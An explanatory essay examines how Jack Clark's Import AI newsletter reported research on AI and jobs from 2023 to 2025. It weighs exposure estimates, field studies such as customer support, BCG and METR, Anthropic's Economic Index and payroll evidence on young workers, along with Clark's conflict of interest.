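# How the Import AI newsletter covered AI's economic effects, 2023 to 2025

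## The newsletter, its author and how it reports a study

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research written by Jack Clark, a British former technology journalist and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. A typical issue summarizes a few new papers or announcements and explains why Clark thinks they matter. From 2023 to 2025 his subjects included generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) and its effects on work: who uses it, which jobs it could change and how soon it might do them alone. Clark's *About* page gives the readership as 70,000 people a week. A more recent biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives it as more than 100,000.

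### From Bloomberg to Anthropic

According to Lake's *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (2026), Clark studied English literature and creative writing. He then covered technology for The Register and Bloomberg, where he wrote about neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, when hardly any other reporter did. He spent two years at Bloomberg printing out research papers and graphing how fast machines were improving at tasks such as recognizing images and playing Atari games. In August 2016 he told a colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that he was leaving because "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the message out in June 2026 on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*).

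Clark joined OpenAI that year and became its policy director. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, where he was head of policy until March 2026. TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026) reported that he then handed that job over to run the Anthropic Institute, a new arm of the company. His title is now Head of Public Benefit. The institute publishes what the company learns about the effects of AI, and Anthropic lists among its teams an Economic Research group that tracks the impact on jobs.

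Clark therefore reports on a technology that his own company sells. Studies in which office workers get more done with a language model are good for Anthropic's sales, and forecasts that AI will soon do most office work help it raise money. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder held about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed to go public. According to Lake, Forbes put Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion after the first day of trading in November 2026. Clark and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledge is not legally binding. These figures date from after 2025, but Clark was a co-founder throughout the period covered here.

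In *Import AI* 321, from March 2023, Clark told readers that he rarely covered OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there and partly because they already got plenty of publicity. He does cover Anthropic's research. *Import AI* 459 (2026) opened with a paper on the growth of the "AI economy" by economists at Anthropic, the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada. Clark named Anthropic as one of their employers in his first sentence.

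There are reasons not to dismiss Clark as a salesman. He was convinced of AI's importance five years before Anthropic existed. He also told *Odd Lots* that he had expected slower progress than some of his colleagues did, and that the automation of coding had surprised him. In a post about a *Politico* interview with Clark, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he tends to ignore AI companies' talk about the future, but that the newsletter makes him take Clark more seriously than most. Willison's judgment concerns Clark's record as a reader of research and does not remove the conflict of interest. Clark's links to the papers he describes are a more practical safeguard, because anyone can compare his account with the original.

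### How Clark builds an item

An item opens with a headline, often a joke or a blunt claim, and a one-line teaser between two sets of dots. Clark then names the institutions behind the work, describes what the researchers did, and reports the results, usually with a quotation or two from the paper. He gives his own view near the end, in a passage headed "Why this matters", followed by the links.

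Readers can easily miss the change of voice at "Why this matters", because Clark writes just as confidently there with less evidence. *Import AI 322*, also from March 2023, has a small example. Researchers at San Jose State University and Vanderbilt University had trained a model on ten years of records to predict when hard drives would fail. Clark reported that it did a reasonable but not stellar job. He then headed his closing passage "once digitized, everything will be predicted" and went on to discuss air conditioning and fusion reactors. His description of the paper is modest and fair, but the broader claim rests on his wider reading and gets little support from a mediocre result on hard drives.

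He can be frank about what he doesn't understand. In the same issue, he wondered why Huawei had trained a very large model on so little text, said he might be "being dumb here", and asked readers to correct him.

Most issues end with a short story under the heading "Tech Tales". Some of the stories imagine future economies. The one in issue 322, "The Experiential Economy", describes a labor market called Mechanical Human, where machines rent people. The machines pay for experiences that nobody has yet turned into data, such as illness, sex and grief. One character gets $30 for two minutes of talk about how it felt to be fired. The narrator sees a fatal car crash, and the app offers him $5,000 an hour to discuss it. One of the machines has died, and the others want to know how humans cope. Clark listed "crowdworkers and crowdmarkets" among his inspirations. The story's economic idea is that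 people might go on earning by selling whatever machines still lack, though the story is not a forecast.

### An example: crowdworkers and ChatGPT

Three months later Clark reported on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the real market whose name he had borrowed. Customers use the website to pay strangers small sums for small tasks. Researchers use it to collect human judgments and writing, some of which goes into training AI systems. In June 2023 three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked how much of that writing was still done by people.

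In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave each worker the abstract of a medical paper and paid a dollar for a summary of about 100 words. They estimated that the task would take at least four minutes. They collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and analyzed 46 after removing duplicates.

The researchers then had to tell machine writing from human writing. Existing detectors did poorly; one caught only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written. So the researchers trained their own classifier. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from a 2019 version of the same task, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT wrote the 320 machine examples. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen in training.

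For each new summary, the classifier produced a probability that a machine had written it. The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) using a cut-off of above 50%, and 15 (33%) using a cut-off of above 98%. The published estimate of 33 to 46% reflects this choice of cut-off but not the uncertainty from the small sample. Together, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures, which do account for that uncertainty, range from 20% to 61%.

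The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting to check the classifier. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but this was weak evidence of machine writing because many had copied phrases from the abstract. The classifier labeled all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared very little text with the abstract, it labeled ten as machine-written at the stricter cut-off. Both results are what a working classifier would produce.

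In *Import AI 333*, Clark ran the story under the headline "chatGPT eats MTurk". He reported the 48 summaries, the 44 workers and the estimate, and began the paragraph with "warning, small sample size!" He also credited the researchers with checking for false alarms. But he made the evidence sound stronger than it was by writing that they had reached their figure through "two uncorrelated methods", the classifier and the record of pasting. The figure came from the classifier alone, and the record of pasting was a check on it. Two separate methods that arrived at the same number would be considerably better evidence. The mistake is easy to make from the paper's abstract, which describes the estimate as a combination of the two.

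Next, under "Why this matters", Clark quoted the authors' view that other writing tasks were probably affected too, if a worker could just give the instructions to a language model. He predicted that crowdwork sites would fill up with people working in tandem with AI, and that customers who wanted purely human work would have to find new platforms and new ways to prove who wrote what. He expected crowdworkers to be early adopters in a shift where "everyone becomes a cyborg".

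That goes far beyond 44 people and one task. The researchers had picked summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so a high rate of use was likely, and they said it was unclear how far the result would carry over to harder tasks. The word "cyborg" also suggests a person and a machine working together, but the researchers could not see whether a worker had edited ChatGPT's text or pasted it in unchanged. Clark's item does not mention the researchers' point that matters most for the workers, which is that a customer could skip them and give the task directly to a language model, probably for less money.

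The team published a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The researchers switched to Prolific, a site that caters to academic research, and gave a larger sample of 161 workers the same kind of task. They estimated that 33 to 35% of the summaries came from a language model, with a confidence interval of 26 to 40% for the main estimate of 33%. That rate was near the bottom of the first study's range, and Clark's basic report held up.

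The follow-up also tested whether customers could reduce workers' use of language models. The researchers divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy the text. A vaguer request, to summarize "in your own words", made no significant difference. When the researchers asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whose behavior strongly suggested ChatGPT use admitted to it.

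Clark's prediction that customers would need entirely new platforms seems somewhat too strong given these results, since a plain request and a small obstacle cut the use by almost half. A customer who needs every answer to be human would still have a serious problem. Both studies looked only at crowdworkers summarizing abstracts, so neither can support a claim about "everyone".

### Four kinds of evidence about AI and jobs

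Neither study tracked the workers' pay or whether customers kept hiring them. That gap is common in research on AI and work, including most of what Clark covered in these years. The research falls into four kinds: exposure estimates, field studies, usage data, and tests or forecasts of automation. Each measures something closely related to jobs, which is easy to mistake for a measure of jobs themselves.

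An exposure estimate starts from a list of the tasks that make up a job, usually taken from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Raters judge which tasks AI could speed up substantially, and the job's exposure is the share of tasks that qualify. Someone who summarized medical papers all day would score close to 100%. The method can cover a whole economy at once, before many people have used the technology. It shows which jobs AI is likely to affect, but not whether anyone will lose their job. If summaries become quick and cheap, customers may order many more of them, or an employer may keep only one summarizer out of five, and the exposure score is the same in both cases.

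Field studies look at people doing their real jobs rather than set exercises in a laboratory. The most convincing ones compare workers who are given an AI tool with others who work without it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say what effect the tool had. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted to using a language model finished about 22% faster, but they had chosen to use it and may have been faster workers anyway. A good field study can measure how much more work gets done, how well it is done, and which workers gain most. It usually covers one firm or occupation for a limited time, and because it follows people who have jobs, it can easily miss people the firm decided not to hire.

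Usage data are records of what people ask an AI system to do. One example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Clark's own company produces from conversations with Claude. Such records show what people do with AI, whereas exposure estimates show only what they could do. Usage data can also help to separate augmentation, in which a person works with the system on a task, from automation, in which the person hands the task over and has little more to do with it. But Anthropic cannot see what happens after the conversation, such as whether the user corrected the answer, threw it away or sent it straight to a client, or whether an employer later cut a job. Its data also leave out people who use only a competitor's product or no AI.

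Tests of automation measure how well an AI system does a piece of work. In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, expert graders compare the result with a professional's. Forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do most tasks, or whole occupations. A test is good evidence of what a system can do once somebody has defined the task and supplied the files, but in many jobs that preparation is a large part of the work. A high score also doesn't mean that firms will adopt the system soon. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and industries diffusion, and it can be slow. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told *Odd Lots* that this was one reason the economy still felt normal in June 2026. He said models often need a great deal of information from inside a company before they are useful there, and people take time to start using them. A forecast of job losses therefore has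 to estimate how fast firms will change as well as how fast the models will improve.

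## Estimates of exposed jobs and studies of workers using AI

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than its predecessor, in March 2023. In issue 321 of Import AI, Clark called it "a vastly capable knowledge worker" and expected it to affect the economy, but he didn't estimate which jobs it would affect or how many. The one change he could point to was in education, which he thought ChatGPT had already altered permanently. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor its business partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, and that people would find its cleverest uses over the following months and years.

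### How "GPTs are GPTs" scored jobs

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper dated one day before that issue, attempted the estimate. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania wrote it. The title is a pun on the name of OpenAI's models and "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that are eventually used almost everywhere.

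The researchers started from O*NET, which breaks about 1,000 occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. Some tasks met this standard with an ordinary chat window, and some did not meet it at all. Others met it only with extra software built around the model, such as a program that lets it search a company's files.

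The researchers then scored each occupation in three ways, giving no credit, half credit or full credit for tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. For example, a job might have ten equally important tasks, of which a chat window would speed up two and extra software would speed up another four. That job is 20%, 40% or 60% exposed, so AI affects "at least half" of it only under the full-credit measure.

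On the middle measure, about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were. Higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface. The share rose to just over 46% with current and likely future software, so most of the exposure came from products that companies had yet to build or sell.

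Another weakness is that the human raters had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI but generally had no first-hand knowledge of the occupations. Someone who has never worked in a law office can easily overlook the part of a paralegal's task that takes the most time. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, with much the same instructions, so one of the raters was a model of the kind being assessed.

The August 2023 version of *GPTs are GPTs* states that it makes no predictions about how fast such models would develop or how fast firms would adopt them. Without that statement, readers could easily mistake the 80% figure for a forecast. Later researchers have tried to fill part of the gap with records of use. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) proposes a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what a language model could do in theory with what people use one for,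 and gives more weight to automated uses. Both economists work at Anthropic and thank Clark in their acknowledgements.

### Support agents with an AI assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the effects of introducing AI at one firm in an exposed job, answering customers' technical questions by text chat. The firm gave its agents an AI assistant that followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

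The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so in any given month some agents had it and others were still waiting. The study relies on comparing how the two groups' work changed, since a busy season or a faulty product would affect both. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 1,300 of the more than 5,000 agents in the data got the assistant.

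In the November 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for novices and less skilled agents. In the version from a year later, which used data on 5,172 agents instead of 5,179, the average gain was 15%. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

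The most likely reason is that the assistant's developers had trained it on past chats and taught it to favor the replies of the best agents. Its suggestions therefore gave new agents the habits of experienced ones from the first day, but gave experienced agents only an imperfect copy of what they already did. The economists also found signs that agents learned from the suggestions and that their English became more fluent, particularly among those outside the United States.

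The study provides strong evidence about one job. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison is weaker than if access had been assigned at random, but the sample is large and the agents were serving real customers. Text chat suits a language model unusually well, because the task is entirely reading and writing short messages and the firm already had thousands of good examples.

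### Consultants and programmers who did worse

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied more varied office work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in a journal in 2026. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with or without GPT-4. The consultants did set exercises rather than client work, so the experiment was not strictly a field study.

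In one exercise, the consultants worked on 18 small assignments that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more assignments than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The weaker half of the consultants gained more than the stronger half, much as novices gained more in customer support.

The researchers designed the other exercise so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants advised a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading to anyone who had not read the notes closely. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 wrote better recommendations, even when they were wrong, which would have made the mistake harder for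 a manager to spot.

Nothing in either exercise indicated which kind it was. An exposure score would class both as office analysis that a language model can speed up. That classification would be accurate about speed, but speed was not the problem with the second exercise.

A study by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, cast doubt on whether AI makes programmers faster. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude models built in.

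The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their misjudgment may matter more than the slowdown, because many surveys of AI's benefits ask workers how much time they save.

METR called the trial "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting", in a summary that Michael Tsai's *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) reprinted. The setting was hard for AI because the programmers had worked on their projects for years and knew the code far better than any model did. They threw away or rewrote much of the AI's output. The trial was also small, with sixteen programmers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

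METR reported a follow-up in February 2026. It estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because the trial's design no longer worked. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted to holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. So the slowdown found in 2025 is a poor guide to the tools of 2026, and programmers' reluctance to work without AI has made such trials harder to run.

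### A result that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US firm that gave 1,018 researchers, in random order, an AI tool for finding new materials. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that the firm filed 39% more patents. The best researchers nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, the reverse of the pattern in customer support.

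Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in his data or findings and recommended that the paper be withdrawn. According to The Atlantic, the research archive that hosted the paper removed it, citing "concerns about the validity of the data" and incomplete ethics approval. The Atlantic, which had interviewed Toner-Rodgers about the study for a podcast, put this news at the top of the episode's description.

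Even careful readers could have missed the paper's problems, because its design seemed good, its results were detailed, and senior economists had praised it. The firm was anonymous, but so was the firm in the customer-support study. A better warning sign was that one student had apparently obtained all the data alone, and nobody else had looked at it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who wrote the customer-support study, worked at two universities and revised their paper in public for more than a year. This gave other people more chances to find an error, though it does not prove their data sound. The student's paper should no longer be treated as evidence for the 44% figure or for the claim that AI favors the best scientists.

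### Clark's reports of AI working alone

*Import AI 326* came out the day after the first draft of the customer-support paper, *Import AI 391* (2024) days after Toner-Rodgers's paper, and *Import AI 420* (2025) four days after METR's trial. None of the three issues covers the study that preceded it. Clark could have covered any of these studies in another week, so the omissions don't show that he passed them over. Around the same dates, he did report on AI systems that did a piece of skilled work by themselves. Readers may draw conclusions about workers from such reports, although no workers took part in the work described.

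In *Import AI 363*, from early 2024, Clark described a test of GPT-4 on 26 puzzles from a hacking competition. Its score would have placed it 135th, ahead of 88.5% of the human players. Clark's teaser said that models like this were "basically equivalent to competent humans for some tasks", which is fair because it claims only some tasks. He also took the result as evidence that AI could augment and accelerate hackers. That went too far, because the researchers had tested the model alone, not a hacker using it. The consultants' experiment had already shown that people using a capable model can do worse than people working without one.

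In issue 420, Clark covered a system from the security company XBOW that looks for holes in other companies' software and reports them through HackerOne, a website that pays for such finds. He wrote that the system had taken "the top rank on HackerOne", and concluded that AI could now compete with "economically incentivized humans". In the passage he quoted, XBOW claimed the top rank only in the US. The ranking is still better evidence about work than a set of puzzles, because the system competed with thousands of people for the same rewards. But the evidence came from XBOW itself, and Clark gives no figure for what the system cost to run or how many of its reports were wrong.

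In an earlier item on the same company, in *Import AI 392* (2024), Clark reported that XBOW's system had found a serious security hole in Scoold, a free question-and-answer program, almost without human help. He made a small slip that matters for jobs when he headed his closing passage "automated bug-fixing". The system only found the bug, and Scoold's developers fixed it, as he had noted a few lines earlier.

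He was more careful with automated science. *Import AI 325* described a system from Carnegie Mellon University that could plan chemistry experiments and had worked out the first step in making ibuprofen. Clark called it a preliminary demonstration but looked forward to research at "machine speed". In *Import AI 383*, from August 2024, he covered The AI Scientist, a system that devises machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them for $10 to $15 each. He said that it could handle only research done in code, that it sometimes invented experimental details, and that the quality of its insights was "dubious at best". He predicted that by the summer of 2026 a tool-using AI would have produced at least one "genuinely interesting" research paper from start to finish.

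The low price is of limited use because somebody has to read the papers to find the good one. The system's creators boasted of hundreds of medium-quality papers a week. At that rate, scientists would spend their time sorting papers instead of writing them, and a laboratory might make no more discoveries than before.

### From a faster task to a firm's output

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas illustrated the general point with the example of a programmer who can write code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings, get approvals and wait for colleagues to review the code. If writing code takes up 40% of her week, doubling her speed frees 20% of the week. That allows at most 25% more output, and only if she can spend the spare time on more of everything, including the reviews. If her colleagues can't review any faster, the firm ships no more than before. Imas added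 that tasks done without AI may even take longer when the firm has not adapted its routines to the AI's output.

Firms can remove such bottlenecks, but it takes time. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) compared AI with the arrival of electric motors in factories. Manufacturers had laid out their buildings around one central engine, which drove all the machines through belts. Electricity made a different layout possible, but the largest gains came only after firms learned to reorganize production around it. The comparison is better evidence that AI's gains will take time than of how long they will take, because an office can change its software much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory.

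Clark reasoned similarly about robots. In issue 392 he admired a new system that could fold shirts and load a washing machine, but noted that most robots fail outside the laboratory because real places vary so much. He wondered how the new system would unload a dishwasher while his toddler removed the forks. He expected useful household robots by the end of the decade and said he would be very surprised to see them in homes at scale before 2027.

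Even a gain that reaches the firm has no fixed effect on jobs. If the support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour and customers send the same number of questions, the firm needs about 13% fewer hours of work. It could cut staff, leave posts empty when people quit, or keep everyone and answer customers sooner.

The saving is also smaller as a share of a firm's total costs. If support agents account for 2% of those costs, saving 13% of their time lowers the total by about a quarter of one percent, before subtracting the price of the AI assistant. Economists who estimate AI's effect on national growth, as Daron Acemoglu has, do a similar calculation across all the tasks in the economy, so a large gain on a few tasks can add little to the total.

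The effect of AI on novices is the hardest to translate into a prediction about jobs. If an AI assistant brings newcomers close to the level of veterans, a firm may prefer to hire newcomers because they cost less. Or it may find that its current staff can handle all the work, and hire nobody. Economists have turned to payroll records of young workers to find out which is happening.

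## Anthropic's data on how Claude is used at work

Payroll records show who has a job but not how people use AI, which an AI company can partly see from the requests people type into its product. On February 10, 2025, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people ask Claude to do (Anthropic, 2025). *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first results. Its 15 authors, all at Anthropic, include Clark.

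### How a conversation becomes a statistic

The researchers sampled a million conversations from the free version of Claude's website and from Pro, a paid version for individuals, during seven-day periods in December 2024 and January 2025. The sample left out business customers. A system called Clio used Claude to label the conversations and gave the researchers only totals. A task appeared in the results only if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, a rule meant to protect users' privacy.

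Claude matched each conversation to a task in O*NET. Because O*NET lists so many tasks, the researchers arranged them as a tree, and Claude worked down from broad groups to a single task. The researchers then looked up the task's occupation and the broad category of work that occupation belonged to. Computer and mathematical occupations, here mostly software, accounted for 37.2% of conversations. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came second with 10.3%, largely because people wanted help with writing. Very few conversations matched tasks involving physical work.

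The researchers also found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, at least half in 11%, and at least three quarters in 4%. For physical therapists, exactly a quarter of tasks appeared in the data, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

Finally, Claude sorted the conversations by how the user worked with it. Two patterns counted as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly reports what happened, typically by pasting in a program's next error message. Three counted as augmentation: improving a piece of work over several rounds, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check something the user had made. Augmentation made up 57% of the conversations and automation 43%.

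These labels describe conversations, so reading them as a forecast for jobs is risky. If a manager refines an advertisement with Claude over ten messages, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if she used to pay a copywriter for that work. A conversation in which Claude writes a shopkeeper's notice in one go counts as automation, though nobody has lost any work.

### What Clark said about the Index

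Clark sent out *Import AI 399* (2025) on the day the Index launched, but the issue has no item on it. *Import AI 400* (2025), sent a week later, has none either, nor do issues 401, 402 and 405 to 410, which run into the spring. He may have covered the Index in another issue, but none of these ten has an account of it where he could have disclosed his part.

Jack Clark made his case in the press instead. Axios first reported the story in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, identifying him as an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. "Society needs information about what that is doing to the world," he said of the AI revolution. He wanted the industry to make itself "legible" through data as well as statements. He also said that AI companies release systems without knowing everything they can do, whereas a carmaker knows how fast its new car goes.

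Axios wrote that only AI companies have a direct view of how people use their tools, and Clark has written something similar. In *Import AI 410*, he imagined an overworked official negotiating with AI companies that "have access to all the high quality information". He didn't want governments to depend on the companies alone. In issue 405, he listed better government monitoring of the economy among the policies worth having whether powerful AI arrives soon or late.

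In issue 405, Clark also discussed an outside study of AI at work. Researchers ran one-day workshops at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, in which staff developed ideas for real products. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. Clark took this to mean that there would be "many smaller, faster moving companies". One-day workshops are weak evidence for that, since most of a company's work comes after the initial idea.

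He was more careful about his own company's data. He told Axios that the differences between delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" were subtle and still emerging. The comparison is rough because he was talking to a reporter, not writing in the newsletter, but he doesn't seem to have oversold the Index.

Clark was inconsistent in these months about disclosing his tie to Anthropic. In issue 409 he defended the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, and admitted that some readers would discount his view because of where he works. In issue 405 he called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best model "by far" on an outside test of long tasks, but the item doesn't mention that his company makes it, which regular readers would have known but new ones might not.

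### What the records leave out

Outsiders can learn a good deal about AI use without a company's help. Handa and colleagues cite surveys from 2023 and 2024 which found that half of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT and 39% of working-age Americans had used generative AI. A survey can cover every AI product, include people who use none, and ask about jobs and pay. But it relies on what people remember, and programmers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed. Clark's case is strongest for the requests users send, because only the companies hold those records, which number in the millions.

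The Index covers only one company's users, however. Axios noted that the large share of software work could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. Claude's website also produced only text, so people who may need images, such as fashion designers, had less reason to use it.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic didn't know what the users did for a living. Deep Ganguli, who leads its societal impacts team, told Axios that the researchers had kept only conversations "that are actually about work". The paper's test was looser, because a conversation only had to resemble a task in some occupation. Handa and colleagues gave the example of questions about nutrition, which may come from dietitians or from people planning their own meals. The 36% figure therefore means that Claude's users brought it work resembling at least a quarter of the tasks in those occupations, whether or not any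 physical therapist, for example, had used it.

The paper's comparison with *GPTs are GPTs* has a similar weakness. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of US workers. Handa and colleagues compared this with their own finding that about 57% of occupations used AI for at least 10% of their tasks. They suggested that use might be moving toward the "forecast", though the earlier study had not made a forecast. The first figure is also a share of workers, while the second is a share of occupations and counts each one equally, however many people it employs.

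Claude labeled the conversations, and it makes mistakes. In issue 399, published on the day of the launch, Clark linked to a blog post in which both ChatGPT and Claude missed an obvious oddity in data they were supposed to analyze. He wrote that AI systems were sometimes "cringe-inducingly dumb". Sorting conversations is probably easier than analyzing data, and the researchers had people check some of the labels, but they accepted that errors remained.

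### Business customers and a changing split

Anthropic has answered some of these objections by publishing more. It had promised an update every six months, but in 2026 it released reports in January, March (Anthropic, 2026) and June. It also publishes the data behind the reports, and outsiders have used them. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) matched the Index to 321 occupations to look for effects on wages and employment from 2015 to 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) introduced a tool that lets people ask Claude questions about the data. But the open data consist of totals, so outsiders can analyze Claude's labels but can't check them against the conversations.

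*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) filled the largest gap in the earlier data by adding businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. It found automation in 77% of this use, compared with about half on the website. The high figure is unsurprising, since firms often connect Claude to their software so that nobody has to type requests by hand. But it changes the first report's reassuring message that people mostly collaborate with AI, because that message came from a sample without the customers most likely to be replacing work.

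On the website, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% in the first report to 39% in August 2025, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models might be taking over more tasks, in which case the people who did those tasks could lose work. Another possible explanation was that users were learning to delegate, which might raise the earnings of those who learned fastest. They added that Claude might simply have attracted different users.

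Part of the change came from how the conversations were labeled. A newer Claude model classed 49% of the August conversations as automation, and an older one classed 45% of them that way. Directive use rose clearly with either model. By November automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation was ahead again at 52%, and Anthropic (2026) conceded that the August figures had overstated the trend. The four-point fall was no larger than the gap between the two models' figures. The definitions affect the results even more. If feedback loops counted as augmentation, automation in the first report would have been about 27% instead of 43%.

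The January 2026 report, which contained the November figures, also added five measures. They cover the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The measure of purpose helps to distinguish a dietitian at work from someone planning their own dinner. The measure of success is weaker because Claude judged its own results. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded at most tasks, but less often at those that would take a person longer.

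In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' conversations. To help fill that gap, it had begun surveying users in April about how AI was changing their work and what they expected from it, and it now reported the first findings.

### Comparing use with employment

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the Index with a US government survey of households to find out whether heavy use of AI was putting people out of work. They first calculated each occupation's "observed exposure". A task counts toward it if *GPTs are GPTs* had rated the task as exposed and people have used Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. They then weighted each task by the time it takes up. If people hand Claude a task that fills 40% of the week and work with Claude on another that fills 20%, the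 job's observed exposure is 50%.

Claude's observed use was far below the theoretical estimates. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude's use covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers had none, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Legal limits and the need for human checks explain some of the gap. For example, a model could help authorize drug refills, but the economists had never seen Claude do it.

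The economists then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The comparison would have revealed a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, so there was no sign of the kind of jump that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast. But the method cannot detect differences smaller than about one percentage point, so unemployment among exposed workers could have risen by a quarter, from 3% to 3.75%, without being detected.

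An unemployment rate also misses people who end up in worse jobs, because government surveys count them as employed. Clark imagined such a person in a story at the end of issue 409. The narrator, a programmer, had welcomed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and then lost a very highly paid career. "I still work, like most of my peers, but the jobs are different," the narrator says.

The strongest sign of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16%, according to Anthropic's summary. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs. The customer-support study had left open whether firms would hire more newcomers or fewer.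 The payroll records suggest fewer, although they can't show each firm's reasons.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern in the household survey. About 2% of young workers started jobs in occupations with no exposure each month, and that rate held steady. Their entry into the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into those occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. The first version of the study reversed the two groups' labels in its hiring chart, and TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected it three days later.

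Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations didn't rise, but that measure leaves out people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer, for example, isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. On the other hand, some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in the jobs they had, found work in another field or gone back to school.

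Research on the whole labor market found a smaller effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the US and reported in October 2025 that the changes so far were unremarkable. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a 10% fall in their number would barely alter the national mix.

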